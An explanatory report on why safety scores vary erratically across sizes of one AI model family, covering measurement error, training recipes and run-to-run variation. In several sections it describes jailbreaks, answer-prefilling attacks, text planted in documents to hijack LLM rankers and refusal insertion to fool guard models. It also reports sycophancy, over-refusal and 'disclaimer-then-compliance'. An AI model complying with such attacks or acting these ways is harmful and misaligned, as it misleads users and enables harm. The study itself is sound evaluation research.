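# Why safety behaviour varies erratically across the sizes of one AI model family

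## Model families and how their safety is scored

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and responds to prompts with text. Developers usually release these models in families, with several sizes under one name and generation, so that customers can choose between higher quality and lower cost. Larger members of a family generally predict text better and handle harder tasks, but their safety scores follow size less regularly. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 family on 1,768 harmful prompts and found unsafe answers to 6.2% of them at one billion parameters, 8.6% at four billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion.

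It is not obvious why the figure rises, then nearly doubles, then falls slightly. Size may change how a model treats a harmful request. But Google may also have trained the four models differently, one of them may have turned out unusually lax by chance, or the test may be too coarse to rank the top two.

### How developers make a family

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training that determine how it turns an input into an output (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, glossary). A model's size is its number of parameters, so an 8B model has eight billion.

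Training begins with pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage. The developer starts with random parameter values and adjusts them over weeks or months until the model predicts the text of its corpus well. A pretraining run is one complete instance of this process, and it produces a base model. A base model continues whatever text it receives. The developer has not yet trained it to behave as an assistant or refuse requests.

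Post-training usually happens in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals if the developer wants them. Preference optimisation uses triples of a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. *WildTrace* (2026) describes its common form, direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the parameters to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for desirable ones. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation matters for model families because a developer can use the largest member to teach the smaller ones, which then acquire their behaviour through a different training process from the largest model's.

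A training recipe consists of the data, stages and settings used to train a model, but not the model's size or random chance. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually explicit recipe. Its 1B base models are each pretrained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then go through supervised fine-tuning on a public mixture that includes three safety datasets, followed by preference optimisation. Chang, Kuo and colleagues leave out two reinforcement-learning stages of the recipe they borrow from because those stages add no safety data. Replacing one of the safety datasets or restoring the missing stages would make it a different recipe.

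A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a training run. In the experiments of Chang and colleagues, the pretraining seed sets both the starting parameters and the order of the training text, while the post-training seed sets only the order of the examples. Two runs with the same seed can still produce different models, because graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences grow over a long training run. When the team repeated one pretraining run with the same seed, the prompts that broke the new models matched those that broke the original ones only slightly better than if the seed had changed, so the chance variation comes from the run as a whole and not just the seed.

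Developers save a model's parameter values in files that *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) calls checkpoints. They save many checkpoints during training, and the model the public downloads is normally one of the last.

### How a test turns answers into a score

A safety test starts with a list of prompts. Some are plain harmful requests. Others are adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in wording designed to get past the model's training. Jailbreaks can be built mechanically from reusable templates. For example, 1,212 of the prompts that Chang and colleagues use combine 300 harmful requests with 91 templates.

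The tester then collects the model's answers. A language model normally picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, and a setting called the temperature controls how far it strays from the most likely word. The same prompt can therefore draw a refusal on one try and a full answer on the next. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) took one answer to each of 440 unsafe requests at temperature 0.7, while Chang and colleagues took 20 answers per prompt at temperature 1.0. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) set the temperature to zero in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, so the model always chose the most likely word. This removes most of the randomness, but it also hides the less typical answers the model might give at a higher temperature.

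Each answer goes to a judge, occasionally a person and mostly another language model, which labels it. The score is the percentage of answers with a given label. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write this out for the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that succeed. Let L be the model, φ its settings and P a prompt, so that the answer is R = L(P; φ). The judge J returns 1 if the answer counts as a success and 0 if not. Over n prompts with one answer each,

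ASR = (1/n) × [J(R₁; P₁) + … + J(Rₙ; Pₙ)].

Their main point is that this number is only an estimate. The tester wants to know α, the probability that a prompt from the whole range of relevant attacks draws an answer that really is harmful, by the criterion an expert would apply. To estimate it, the tester uses a judge in place of the expert and n prompts in place of the whole range. The difference between the attack success rate and α is measurement error. A poor criterion is a separate fault that careful measurement cannot fix. For example, a perfectly accurate count of answers containing the word "hibiscus" would not measure harm.

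Studies use the label "attack success rate" for different criteria. Chang and colleagues report a non-refusal rate, which counts every coherent answer that is not a refusal, whether or not it is harmful. Deniz and colleagues count answers that their judge labels unsafe. The choice of criterion can change the rate considerably. For the first Gemma generation, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports a non-refusal rate of 59.4% and a harmful-answer rate of 21.3%.

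### Four behaviours that need not move together

A refusal is an answer in which the model declines to engage with the request. Harmful compliance is an answer that provides the harmful content requested. A model can also answer a dubious prompt helpfully without doing harm, so the rates of refusal and harmful compliance need not add up to 100%. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request that sounds dangerous. Al Hasan and Biswas define over-refusal as the probability of a refusal given a benign prompt, and harmful compliance as the probability of an unsafe answer given a toxic prompt.

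Across 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas find almost no relation between how often a model refuses benign prompts and how often it complies with toxic ones (a correlation of −0.032). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of benign prompts and complied harmfully with 0.30% of toxic ones, DeepSeek-R1-7B had rates of 0.26% and 29.71%, and Airavata-7B, a model from India, did badly on both, with 40.70% and 11.70%. Deniz and colleagues find a strong link across a different panel of 24 models, where those that are safer on harmful prompts also refuse more benign ones (a rank correlation of 0.836). The two studies also used different prompts. Several of the models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested had almost no harmful compliance, which leaves little variation to correlate, whereas Deniz and colleagues selected prompts because they separate models. The strength of the relation probably depends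 on how hard the test is. In either case, a model can improve on a refusal test by refusing more of everything, and only a second test with harmless prompts will reveal this.

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear even at the cost of accuracy, is less like the other three. Testing for it requires no harmful prompt, since a tester can state a wrong opinion and see whether the model agrees.

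Each of these can change differently with size. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, collected the reported trends for each risk, most of them from two to five sizes of one family, and found no common direction. Studies of sycophancy tend to report that it grows with size. Some studies of jailbreaks report that larger models do better, some that they do worse, and some that size has no relation to the results. Trends can also move in opposite directions within one family. Between the 7B and 72B sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that read images, errors from language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7% while visual sycophancy rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. A claim that "safety" rises or falls with size is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the behaviour and the test.

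### Four sources of difference between two sizes

Suppose a 4B and a 12B model from one family score differently on the same test. The difference can come from four places, and a simple sum keeps them apart:

observed score = size effect + recipe effect + run effect + measurement error

The size effect is the part of the variation in safety behaviour that comes from the number of parameters alone. To isolate it, an experimenter trains models of several sizes on the same recipe, repeating each size several times to average out differences between runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) uses this design, with ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, but it covers only base models and so doesn't measure the effects of safety training. The experimenter must also decide whether to train larger models on more text. Canale notes that a larger model needs more text to make the best use of its parameters, so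 parameter count alone is an ambiguous scale. Keeping the amount of text fixed leaves the larger models relatively undertrained, but increasing it changes something besides size.

The recipe effect comes from differences in training data, stages and settings. Isolating it requires holding size constant, varying the recipe and, again, training each version more than once. The run effect is whatever changes between training runs with the same size and recipe.

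Chang and colleagues separated the effects of recipe and run at 1B. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then gave each base model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, for 150 models in all. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variation in the models' average non-refusal rate on adversarial prompts, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. So about half of the variation was unrelated to the developer's choices. The intervals around these shares are wide (12% to 70% for the data, 16% to 59% for the run), and the shares depend on how different the 25 datasets are from one another, so a more varied collection would increase the data's share. Even so, the run effect is hard to treat as negligible.

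Measurement error is the variation in a model's safety score when the checkpoint stays the same. A tester can isolate it by giving the same checkpoint new prompts, sampling new answers or changing the judge. Its simplest component comes from which prompts happen to be chosen. For a true rate p and n independent prompts, the standard error from this component is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% margin is about twice that on either side. At a rate of 15% with 1,768 prompts, the margin is ±1.7 percentage points, already wider than the 1.1-point gap between the two largest Gemma 3 models.

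This margin does not include the run effect, though many reports present it as the full uncertainty. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that repeated the same fine-tuning with new seeds, keeping the data, the settings and a 1,000-item benchmark fixed. The sampling margin was ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. The benchmark measured accuracy, so safety scores may vary more or less than this.

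The sum is a simplification because the effects can depend on one another. Canale cites an older red-teaming experiment, in which testers attacked models from 2.7B to 52B parameters to find their faults. Among the models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, while the models trained without it showed no trend with size. The effect of size therefore depended on the training recipe, so a single number could not have described it.

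### Why a released family cannot separate them

A public family normally has one finished model per size, so size, training recipe and training run all change together from one model to the next. Nobody can calculate their separate effects from the scores. Testing with more prompts reduces only measurement error. An outsider can isolate that error by downloading a checkpoint and retesting it, but cannot isolate the other three factors.

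Researchers who work with released models have to make assumptions about how those models were trained. *aiXamine* (2026) assumes that the sizes within each of the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families share the same post-training. If so, its plot of overall scores, which rise up to about 4B and then flatten, shows the effect of size. If the developers trained their small models differently, the flattening could equally be due to a change in training at about that size. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) finds no general correlation between size and safety. It draws no firm conclusions about model architecture, because safety data, training methods and effort are not comparable across models. The same problem affects comparisons between two sizes of one family if they were trained differently.

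Developers could in principle repeat their own training runs, but the cost grows with model size. *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats retraining large models with new seeds as too expensive and proposes a cheaper proxy, the variation in score among the last few checkpoints of one run. That variation cannot show what score a second run would have reached.

### One bend or several reversals

Scores are non-monotonic if they change direction at least once as model size increases. The term covers both smooth patterns with a single bend, such as a rise and then a fall, and patterns that jump up and down with several reversals. A reversal is a pair of neighbouring sizes whose scores are ordered against the family's overall trend.

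We would expect a single bend if two opposing tendencies grew with model size at different rates. A small model may fail to understand a disguised request and so produce nothing harmful, a medium-sized one may understand it and comply, and a large one may understand it well enough to see what is wrong with it. A jagged line is much harder to explain by size, because the effect of size would have to change direction repeatedly. Differences in training recipe, chance variation between training runs and measurement error can all easily produce a jagged line, since each can raise or lower one model's score regardless of how it affects the next size's.

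The two are hard to tell apart in small families. Results across k sizes can change direction at most k − 2 times, so three models can show at most one change and four can show at most two. Gemma 3's unsafe-answer rates change direction once. In the same study's privacy test, the models withstood 29.8%, 23.9%, 37.5% and 25.4% of attempts to extract personal data, in order of increasing size, so the rate changed direction twice, the maximum for four sizes.

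Research on ordinary abilities also distinguishes changes of direction from scatter. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. They sorted the other 28 into several kinds of irregularity, including results that change direction and results that improve but scatter widely. The shape could depend on the set-up. On one test of common-sense questions, results changed direction in one research group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's, which used a different model architecture, different prompts and a different number of answer choices. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), better metrics remove some of this irregularity but not all of it. A change of direction alone is therefore not proof of a size effect either.

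Repeating the training and the evaluation distinguishes the explanations. If size causes a bend, the bend should stay in place when someone retrains the whole family on one recipe with new seeds, and models of intermediate size should fall on the curve. If run effects cause a zigzag, retraining will produce another zigzag with its peaks at different sizes. If the recipes cause it, the zigzag will remain with new seeds but disappear once every size has the same recipe. If measurement causes it, the zigzag will shift when someone tests the old checkpoints on new prompts, even without retraining.

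## Safety scores of released models, size by size

### Gemma 3 on freshly written prompts

Older safety tests barely distinguish the four Gemma 3 models. On the public aiXamine leaderboard, which uses fixed sets of prompts, they score 93.3%, 92.5%, 92.4% and 92.2% for safety, from smallest to largest. Deniz and colleagues built SSP-Bench to distinguish models that score alike on such tests. They used a language model to draft new prompts from documented AI incidents and existing red-team collections, then kept 1,768 of the 4,656 candidates, favouring those on which a panel of other models disagreed. This selection exaggerates differences by design, so the resulting rates are a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, but better evidence of which model does worse.

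The same paper tested the family on 684 harmless prompts that sound risky and on 1,281 factual questions.

| Gemma 3 size | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts | Wrong answers to factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 6.2% | 3.7% | 53.6% |
| 4B | 8.6% | 0.4% | 25.8% |
| 12B | 15.6% | 0.4% | 17.3% |
| 27B | 14.5% | 0.3% | 14.4% |

Factual errors fall with each increase in model size, as expected, but unsafe answers mostly rise. The 1B model also refuses about ten times as many harmless prompts as the other sizes do, so part of its good safety score probably comes from refusing more prompts of all kinds.

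The jump from 4B to 12B is the best-supported part of the pattern. It is 6.9 percentage points, about six times its standard error, and it appears in eight of the nine harm categories. The small fall from 12B to 27B was already doubtful because of the sampling margin, and it is not consistent across categories. The 27B model does better on cyber threats and illegal activity but worse on violence and sexual content.

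Deniz and colleagues attribute the rise to a pattern they call "disclaimer-then-compliance", in which the larger model opens with an ethical warning and then supplies the harmful content in full. One prompt was a request for ways to exploit a teammate's fear of letting the team down, so that he accepts the blame for someone else's mistake. The 27B model gave a strong disclaimer followed by step-by-step manipulation with scripts for the conversation, while the 1B model flatly refused. In a second example, about getting posts on eating disorders past moderators, the 1B model gave vague advice on phrasing instead of refusing. The answer counted as safe because it contained no evasion techniques, but their absence looks more like a lack of ability than caution.

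The explanation is plausible for the smallest and largest models. But it comes from reading answers to a separate set of red-team prompts, and the paper gives examples of the habit without counting how often it occurs at each size. The paper also doesn't explain why the 12B model does worst.

In the paper's main results, the 27B model is safe on 85.5% of prompts, but a table comparing two judges lists it at only 13.5%. Other models also score lower in that table (Llama 3.3 70B has 26.3% instead of 51.7%), and the paper does not explain the differences. The rates for the four Gemma sizes are consistent across the main tables, but the discrepancy is a good reason to want a second measurement.

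Other families behave differently on the same prompts. Qwen3.5 models are safe on 98.6% of them at 4B, 98.7% at 9B and 99.1% at 27B, a difference of only half a percentage point. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models improve from 97.1% at 20B to 99.4% at 120B. In the Llama 3 family, the 70B model is the least safe of all 24 models tested and the 8B model is somewhat safer, but the 3B and 1B models do not continue that trend. The decline in safety among larger Gemma 3 models on this test is therefore not a general effect of size.

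### Thirteen families without a common trend

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* is a broader study of 32 open models from thirteen families, ranging from 3B to 235B parameters. It used about 22,000 prompts and 56 jailbreak techniques. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a guard model (one trained to classify text as safe or harmful), labelled each response nine times, and the study used the majority label.

Each model's headline score is its worst-case attack success rate, averaged over five datasets. The worst case for each dataset is the highest rate across several settings. In some of these settings, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer, which is far more effective than adding the same words to the user's prompt.

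By this score, larger models do worse in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek-R1-Distilled families and better in Gemma 3. The study finds no consistent scaling law, but concludes that larger models tend to be more vulnerable in most open families. The evidence for that conclusion is limited, because some families, such as Seed-OSS, appear at only one size, and the Gemma trend rests on two models, the 12B and the 27B. The order of those two models does match the small fall SSP-Bench recorded between them, which makes that fall a little more credible.

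Which of two sizes scores as safer can also depend on how the tester runs them. Qwen3 models can be set to write out their reasoning before they answer. On SORRY-Bench prompts with reasoning off, the 8B model gave harmful responses to 8.8% and the 32B model to 7.0%. With reasoning on, the rates for the same models were 15.6% and 21.9%. Much of the reversal comes from the scoring rule, which counts a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer is harmful. The 32B model wrote harmful reasoning on 16.8% of prompts and the 8B model on 9.5%, but the rates for their final answers differed by less than two points.

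### A jagged line with 4,096 trials per point

Both surveys pool many kinds of harmful request, so it is hard to see what any one model is doing. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a much narrower behaviour. Some search systems use a language model as a ranker, which reads a query and several documents and picks the most relevant. An attacker can plant text in a document to get the model to pick it. One type of attack instructs the model to choose that document. Another, called decision criteria hijacking, redefines "relevant" so that the document qualifies.

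The model first chooses between documents without any attack. The experimenters then insert the planted text into a document that the model did not choose and ask again. The attack succeeds if the model switches to that document. No answer contains anything harmful, so the experiment measures resistance to manipulation, not refusal.

With two documents, the criteria attack succeeded against Qwen3 in 75.3% of trials at 0.6B, 3.3% at 1.7B, 8.0% at 8B, 98.2% at 14B and 95.4% at 32B. Each rate comes from 4,096 trials, so the sampling margin would be at most ±1.5 points if the trials were independent. Trials that share a query are not fully independent, so the real margin is wider, but not by enough to explain the 72-point gap between the two smallest models. A second set of search queries produced nearly the same rates for the four larger models, so the irregularity is not due to the particular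 queries used.

The pattern across sizes depends on the task. When the same five models chose among four documents under the same criteria attack, the success rates were 36.8%, 70.6%, 83.8%, 96.7% and 96.3%, an almost steady rise. The 1.7B model is therefore not resistant to this attack in general. Something about the two-document format makes it keep its first choice, and an explanation based on size would have to account for why the effect disappears with four documents.

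Yin and colleagues' experiment repeats work by Qian and colleagues (2025), using the original code and the same released models. For the two-document criteria attack, the two studies' results agree to within 0.3 points for seven of the eight models they share. The exception is Qwen3-8B, whose result fell from 26.8% to 8.0%. The table compares this setting with one in which the planted text directly instructs the model to choose a document from a set of four. The original study did not include the 0.6B model.

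| Qwen3 size | Two documents, criteria attack: original | Two documents, criteria attack: rerun | Four documents, direct instruction: original | Four documents, direct instruction: rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | – | 75.3% | – | 75.5% |
| 1.7B | 3.1% | 3.3% | 92.1% | 73.0% |
| 8B | 26.8% | 8.0% | 71.6% | 87.2% |
| 14B | 98.2% | 98.2% | 91.3% | 88.9% |
| 32B | 95.1% | 95.4% | 92.1% | 90.0% |

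In the two-document setting, the rerun changes one value but not the shape of the line. In the four-document setting, the original figures drop by 20 points between 1.7B and 8B and then recover, while the rerun rises at every step from 1.7B upwards. A reader of the original study alone could reasonably have asked what was special about the 8B model, but the rerun shows no drop there.

Yin and colleagues suspect that small differences in the computing environment caused the discrepancy, but they could not identify the cause without the original set-up. They used a newer version of the software that runs the models and some different graphics cards, and they chose their own numerical precision settings because the original study had not recorded its own. This is measurement error, because both teams tested the same checkpoints. The usual margin of error leaves it out, so more trials on either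 machine would only have made each team more confident in its own number.

The ranker results rule out sampling error as the cause of the largest jumps, and their close agreement at most sizes makes a software fault unlikely at those sizes. They do not separate the effects of size, training recipe and training run. All 4,096 trials at 1.7B used the same checkpoint, so they measure its behaviour very precisely but provide very little evidence about 1.7B models in general.

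Gemma 3 is a second example. Yin and colleagues describe its vulnerability as rising largely steadily with size, but in the two-document criteria setting the rates, from smallest to largest model, are 3.9%, 38.2%, 91.6% and 71.0%. The original study also found 91.6% and 71.0% for the two largest models, so the drop between them comes from the checkpoints themselves.

The 1B model appeared to resist attacks because it ranked documents so badly that an attack could do little further damage. In a fuller test, a keyword search first retrieved documents and the model then reordered them. The keyword search alone scored 0.51 on nDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. After Gemma 3 1B reordered the results, the score fell to 0.23, and planted text barely changed it. Low attack success among the smallest models in a family can mean that they cannot do the task.

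### Gemini Pro against Gemini Flash

Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, but many sell a larger and a smaller model under one name. Google's Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash are such a pair, and which of the two is more sycophantic changes between generations. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, tested eight Gemini variants on 350 prompts under three system prompts and collected 8,830 responses. The prompts included false claims from supposed experts and outright demands for praise. A judge scored each response from 1 (neutral or appropriately firm) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement with a false or harmful premise).

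In the 2.5 generation, the larger model, Pro, was more sycophantic than Flash, averaging 1.94 to Flash's 1.71. In the 3.0 generation, Pro averaged 1.46 and Flash 1.53. Keough reads the 2.5 result as a sign that better reasoning helped the model find grounds for agreement, and the 3.0 result as a return to normal scaling.

The second result, a gap of 0.07, is too small to support much. For comparison, an instruction to correct false premises instead of agreeing with them lowered the average across all variants from 2.21 to 1.16. The judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the eight models tested and received the best score. Keough checked it against another developer's model, DeepSeek V3, and found no clear sign that it favoured itself, but there were too few comparisons to settle a gap this small. The scoring software could also switch to another Gemini model when the main judge's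 quota ran out, and the records do not show which judge scored which response. The 2.5 result is more convincing because its gap is three times as large. At the least, the larger model's disadvantage did not persist into the next generation.

The models rank differently again on harmful requests. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) tested the same 2.5 generation on 400 harmful requests wrapped in published jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded on 9.4% of requests with Pro and 13.4% with Flash, a difference a little under twice its standard error. If the difference is real, the larger model was more likely to flatter users but less likely to help them do harm.

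*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* reports that Gemini 3's rate of harmful responses depends much more on the type of attack than on whether the model is Pro or Flash. On AdvBench, a set of 520 plain harmful requests, Pro gave harmful responses to 1.5% and Flash to 0.8%, a difference of four answers. When the attacker supplied the start of the model's answer, the rates rose to 75.8% for Pro and 83.9% for Flash. A buyer who compared the two only on plain requests would see a slight advantage for Flash and miss the weakness both models share.

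### Small and large guard models

Guard models, which screen the prompts or answers of other models, also come in several sizes. A developer would like to use a small one because it has to run on every message. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, tested whether an irrelevant sentence can mislead these guards. They inserted a stock refusal, such as an apology followed by "I cannot fulfill your request", into answers already labelled harmful, without removing the harmful content, and counted how often a guard changed its verdict from harmful to harmless.

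The tests covered six settings, with the refusal inserted at the beginning, middle or end of answers from two test sets. On average, Llama Guard 3 1B changed its verdict 7.5 points more often than the 8B version, but it did so less often than the 8B when the refusal came at the beginning of answers from the second test set. GuardReasoner had a similar average gap, and the order also reversed in one setting, though a different one. Qwen3Guard had an average gap of 7.0 points and no reversal.

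The larger guards mostly do better in these results, and one exception in six settings would not be surprising by chance. However, a guard can only change its verdict on an answer that it first classified as harmful, so one that misses many harmful answers from the start has fewer verdicts to change and can look robust. A reversal may therefore reflect differences in how well the guards detect harmful answers, as well as in their susceptibility to the trick.

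In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. The Llama Guard models accepted 97% to 99% of the harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of the harmful ones. When detection is this poor, it matters little in practice whether the 1B or the 8B version scores higher.

Young's results also matter for surveys that use guard models as judges. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but scored 91.0% on prompts from public collections and 33.8% on 145 prompts written for the study. The thirteen-family survey used the same guard, though to classify answers rather than prompts, and its five datasets are all public. Even so, a judge whose accuracy varies this much with the material could easily be more accurate for one model size than another if their answers differ in style.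 A majority of nine votes would not help, because the votes would share the same systematic errors.

### Surveys in which larger models are safer

Researchers disagreed about whether size affects safety before any of these models were released. HarmBench, a shared set of attacks and harmful requests from 2024, compared model families between 7B and 70B parameters and found no link between size and robustness within a family, according to Pal. HarmBench suggested that training data and procedure mattered more. Several later studies provide substantial evidence that larger models are safer.

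Pal's own results show most clearly that jailbreaks succeed less often on larger models. He tested three sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Llama on 400 plain harmful requests and on the same requests wrapped in published jailbreaks. For Qwen2.5, the success rate of the wrapped requests fell from 70.8% at 0.5B to 51.2% at 7B and 12.6% at 72B. For Llama, it fell from 65.6% at 1B to 53.8% at 3B and 17.4% at 70B. These differences are far larger than sampling error. The plain requests succeeded much less often, but their success rates also fell with size.

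The smallest models often gave confused replies that were neither clear refusals nor clear compliance (31.1% of the time for Qwen2.5-0.5B), and some of these may have been counted as successful attacks. As a stress test, Pal subtracts every such reply from the attack success rate. From smallest to largest, the rates are then about 40%, 39% and 11% for Qwen2.5 and about 41%, 36% and 15% for Llama. Most of the difference between the two smaller sizes disappears, and most of the remaining decline is between the middle size and the largest.

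The set-up also changes at that point. Pal ran the smaller models on a free cloud graphics card in a compressed form that stores each parameter in four bits, whereas commercial services hosted the largest ones. The two small Llama models also come from a different generation (3.2) than the large one (3.1). He points out that the design cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of how the models were run. He also cites research in which four-bit compression usually changed refusals only mildly, so compression probably does not account for a drop of more than 20 points. The 70B-class models most likely have a real advantage. The results cannot show whether safety improves steadily up to that size, because Pal tested no Qwen2.5 model between 7B and 72B and no Llama model between 3B and 70B.

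In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models control of a simulated hospital robot and issued 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medicine. A response counted as a violation if the judge, GPT-5.4, found that it broke at least one principle of the American Medical Association's code of ethics. The average violation rate was 54.4%, and rates for individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%.

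Among the 46 open models of known size, larger ones tended to commit fewer violations (a rank correlation of −0.357). Newer models were also safer, and size and date are easily confused, so Nakao and Takemoto fitted a regression with both. It covered 45 models in four families:

violation rate = 0.692 − 0.105 × size − 0.130 × release date + family term + residual

Size is the logarithm of the parameter count, and both size and date are measured in standard deviations from the mean. A model one standard deviation larger than average therefore has a predicted violation rate 10.5 points lower. The effects of size and date are both statistically clear, and the family term is practically zero.

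The residual variance is 0.022, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15 points. The scatter around the trend is therefore larger than the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in size. The study describes an average slope that is compatible with frequent reversals between neighbouring sizes, so it does not contradict the irregular results from single families.

Some of its results look as erratic as any in the other surveys. Gemma 3 1B had a violation rate above 80%, among the worst of the 72 models, although it is the safest Gemma 3 model on SSP-Bench. Perhaps it detects harm in an openly harmful question but not in a short, ordinary-sounding command to a robot. Google's medical versions of Gemma 3 had more violations than the general model at 4B and fewer at 27B. Additional training can apparently improve safety at one size and reduce it at another, unless one of the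 two results is an accident of a single training run.

*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest unbroken improvement. The researchers put 1,128 harmful questions to 19 models that reason before answering, and combined ten measurements of the reasoning and the answer into one score out of 100. Scores in the DeepSeek-R1 series rise with each increase in size across seven models, from 33.8 at 1.5B through 42.0 at 14B to 51.4 at 671B. The series is not strictly one family, since the six smaller models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on outputs from the largest one. The scores also rise by only 0.3 points in total between 14B and 70B.

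Qwen3's safety score rises from 37.1 at 0.6B to 71.0 at 14B, then drops to 69.8 at 32B and 54.0 at 235B. Gao and colleagues suggest that very capable models develop an "always-help" tendency and rationalise harmful requests as legitimate exercises. The 235B model recognises harmful intent less often than the 14B model, which fits their account. But it is one checkpoint, and it differs from the 14B model in architecture as well as size. The smaller Qwen3 30B-A3B has a similar architecture, activating only about three billion of its parameters for each word, and it has the best score in the study, 76.4.

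Combining measurements into an overall score also smooths the trend across sizes. The share of questions that Qwen3 models did not explicitly refuse was 95.4% at 1.7B, 54.0% at 4B, 70.2% at 8B, 59.5% at 14B and 46.2% at 32B. Refusals therefore became less frequent from 4B to 8B, even though the overall score improved. One of the ten measurements gives higher scores to longer and denser responses, but length and density are at best loose indicators of safety.

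The surveys disagree most about the DeepSeek series. Larger distilled models are safer in SafeRBench and less safe in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, and Pal cites a third study in which an automated attack succeeded on about 33% of attempts at 1.5B and 55% at 32B. SafeRBench's harmful questions include no added attack, so the results may differ because larger distilled models are better at recognising an undisguised harmful request but also more responsive to adversarial text. The ranker results are consistent with this explanation, but Pal's own results for Qwen2.5 and Llama are not, because the largest models in those families resisted jailbreaks best. The explanation may hold for some families and kinds of attack, but nobody has shown that it holds generally.

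### What testing more families would not settle

Testing more families would reduce these conflicts but not fully resolve them. If developers' training choices varied at random from one size to the next, the effects of those choices would cancel out over many families, and the average slope would approach the effect of size.

Differences in training between small and large models are unlikely to be random, because developers have practical reasons to train the two differently and to do so in similar ways. If most developers train small models on a large model's answers, for instance, every additional family repeats the same bias, and averaging over more families makes the estimated slope more precise without removing that bias. The regression by Nakao and Takemoto adjusts for release date and family but not for how the developer trained each size, so its size coefficient includes the effect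 of any training difference that usually accompanies size.

The scatter around the slope is even harder to interpret. Retesting can expose measurement error, as it did for Qwen3-8B in the ranker experiments. It can also confirm a difference between two released models, as when two teams using different machines both found that Gemma 3 27B withstands one attack about 20 points better than the 12B. But retesting the released 27B can't show whether a second 27B model trained with the same recipe would have the same advantage.

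## How training differs between the sizes of one family

Some developers publish reports on how they trained each size of a model family. These reports seldom explain why one size scores as safer than another, but they can show whether two sizes had the same training recipe. In several of the families that the surveys compared, the sizes were not all trained the same way.

### Qwen3, stage by stage

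Alibaba's Qwen3 family has eight models. Six are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. The other two are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For example, the 235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion per token.

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one pretraining process for all eight Qwen3 models. Each model trained on more than 30 trillion tokens of general text, then on about five trillion tokens with a higher share of science, code and reasoning, and finally on hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents. The team chose the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the batch size (how much text each update uses) separately for each model.

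Post-training divides the family. The 32B and the 235B-A22B went through four stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on long worked examples of reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems.
3. Further fine-tuning on a mix of answers with and without written reasoning, so that users can switch the reasoning on or off.
4. Reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. Some rewards come from fixed rules, some from a model that compares the answer with a reference, and some from a reward model trained on people's preferences.

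The 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 30B-A3B models skipped the reinforcement-learning stages and learned from a larger model in the family, in two phases. In off-policy distillation, the smaller model (the student) is trained to imitate answers that the larger model (the teacher) has already generated. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's at the same point. This can correct mistakes that the student makes, including some that would never appear in the teacher's answers.

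Alibaba had a good reason to train the small models differently. Yang and colleagues took an 8B checkpoint that had finished off-policy distillation and continued its training separately in two ways. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a mathematics contest from 55.0% to 67.6% and used 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. Any developer with a strong large model has the same incentive to distil its small ones.

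The later training stages affect more than mathematical ability. The team tested the 32B, with reasoning on, after each of its last three stages. Its score on an in-house test of whether a model notices that a question is not factual rose from 50.4 to 61.3 and then 68.1, while its score on the mathematics contest fell from 83.8 to 81.4. Neither test measures how the model handles harmful requests, and refusal is not among the five capabilities the team lists as targets of stage four. The preference data may well have rewarded refusals, but this is a guess.

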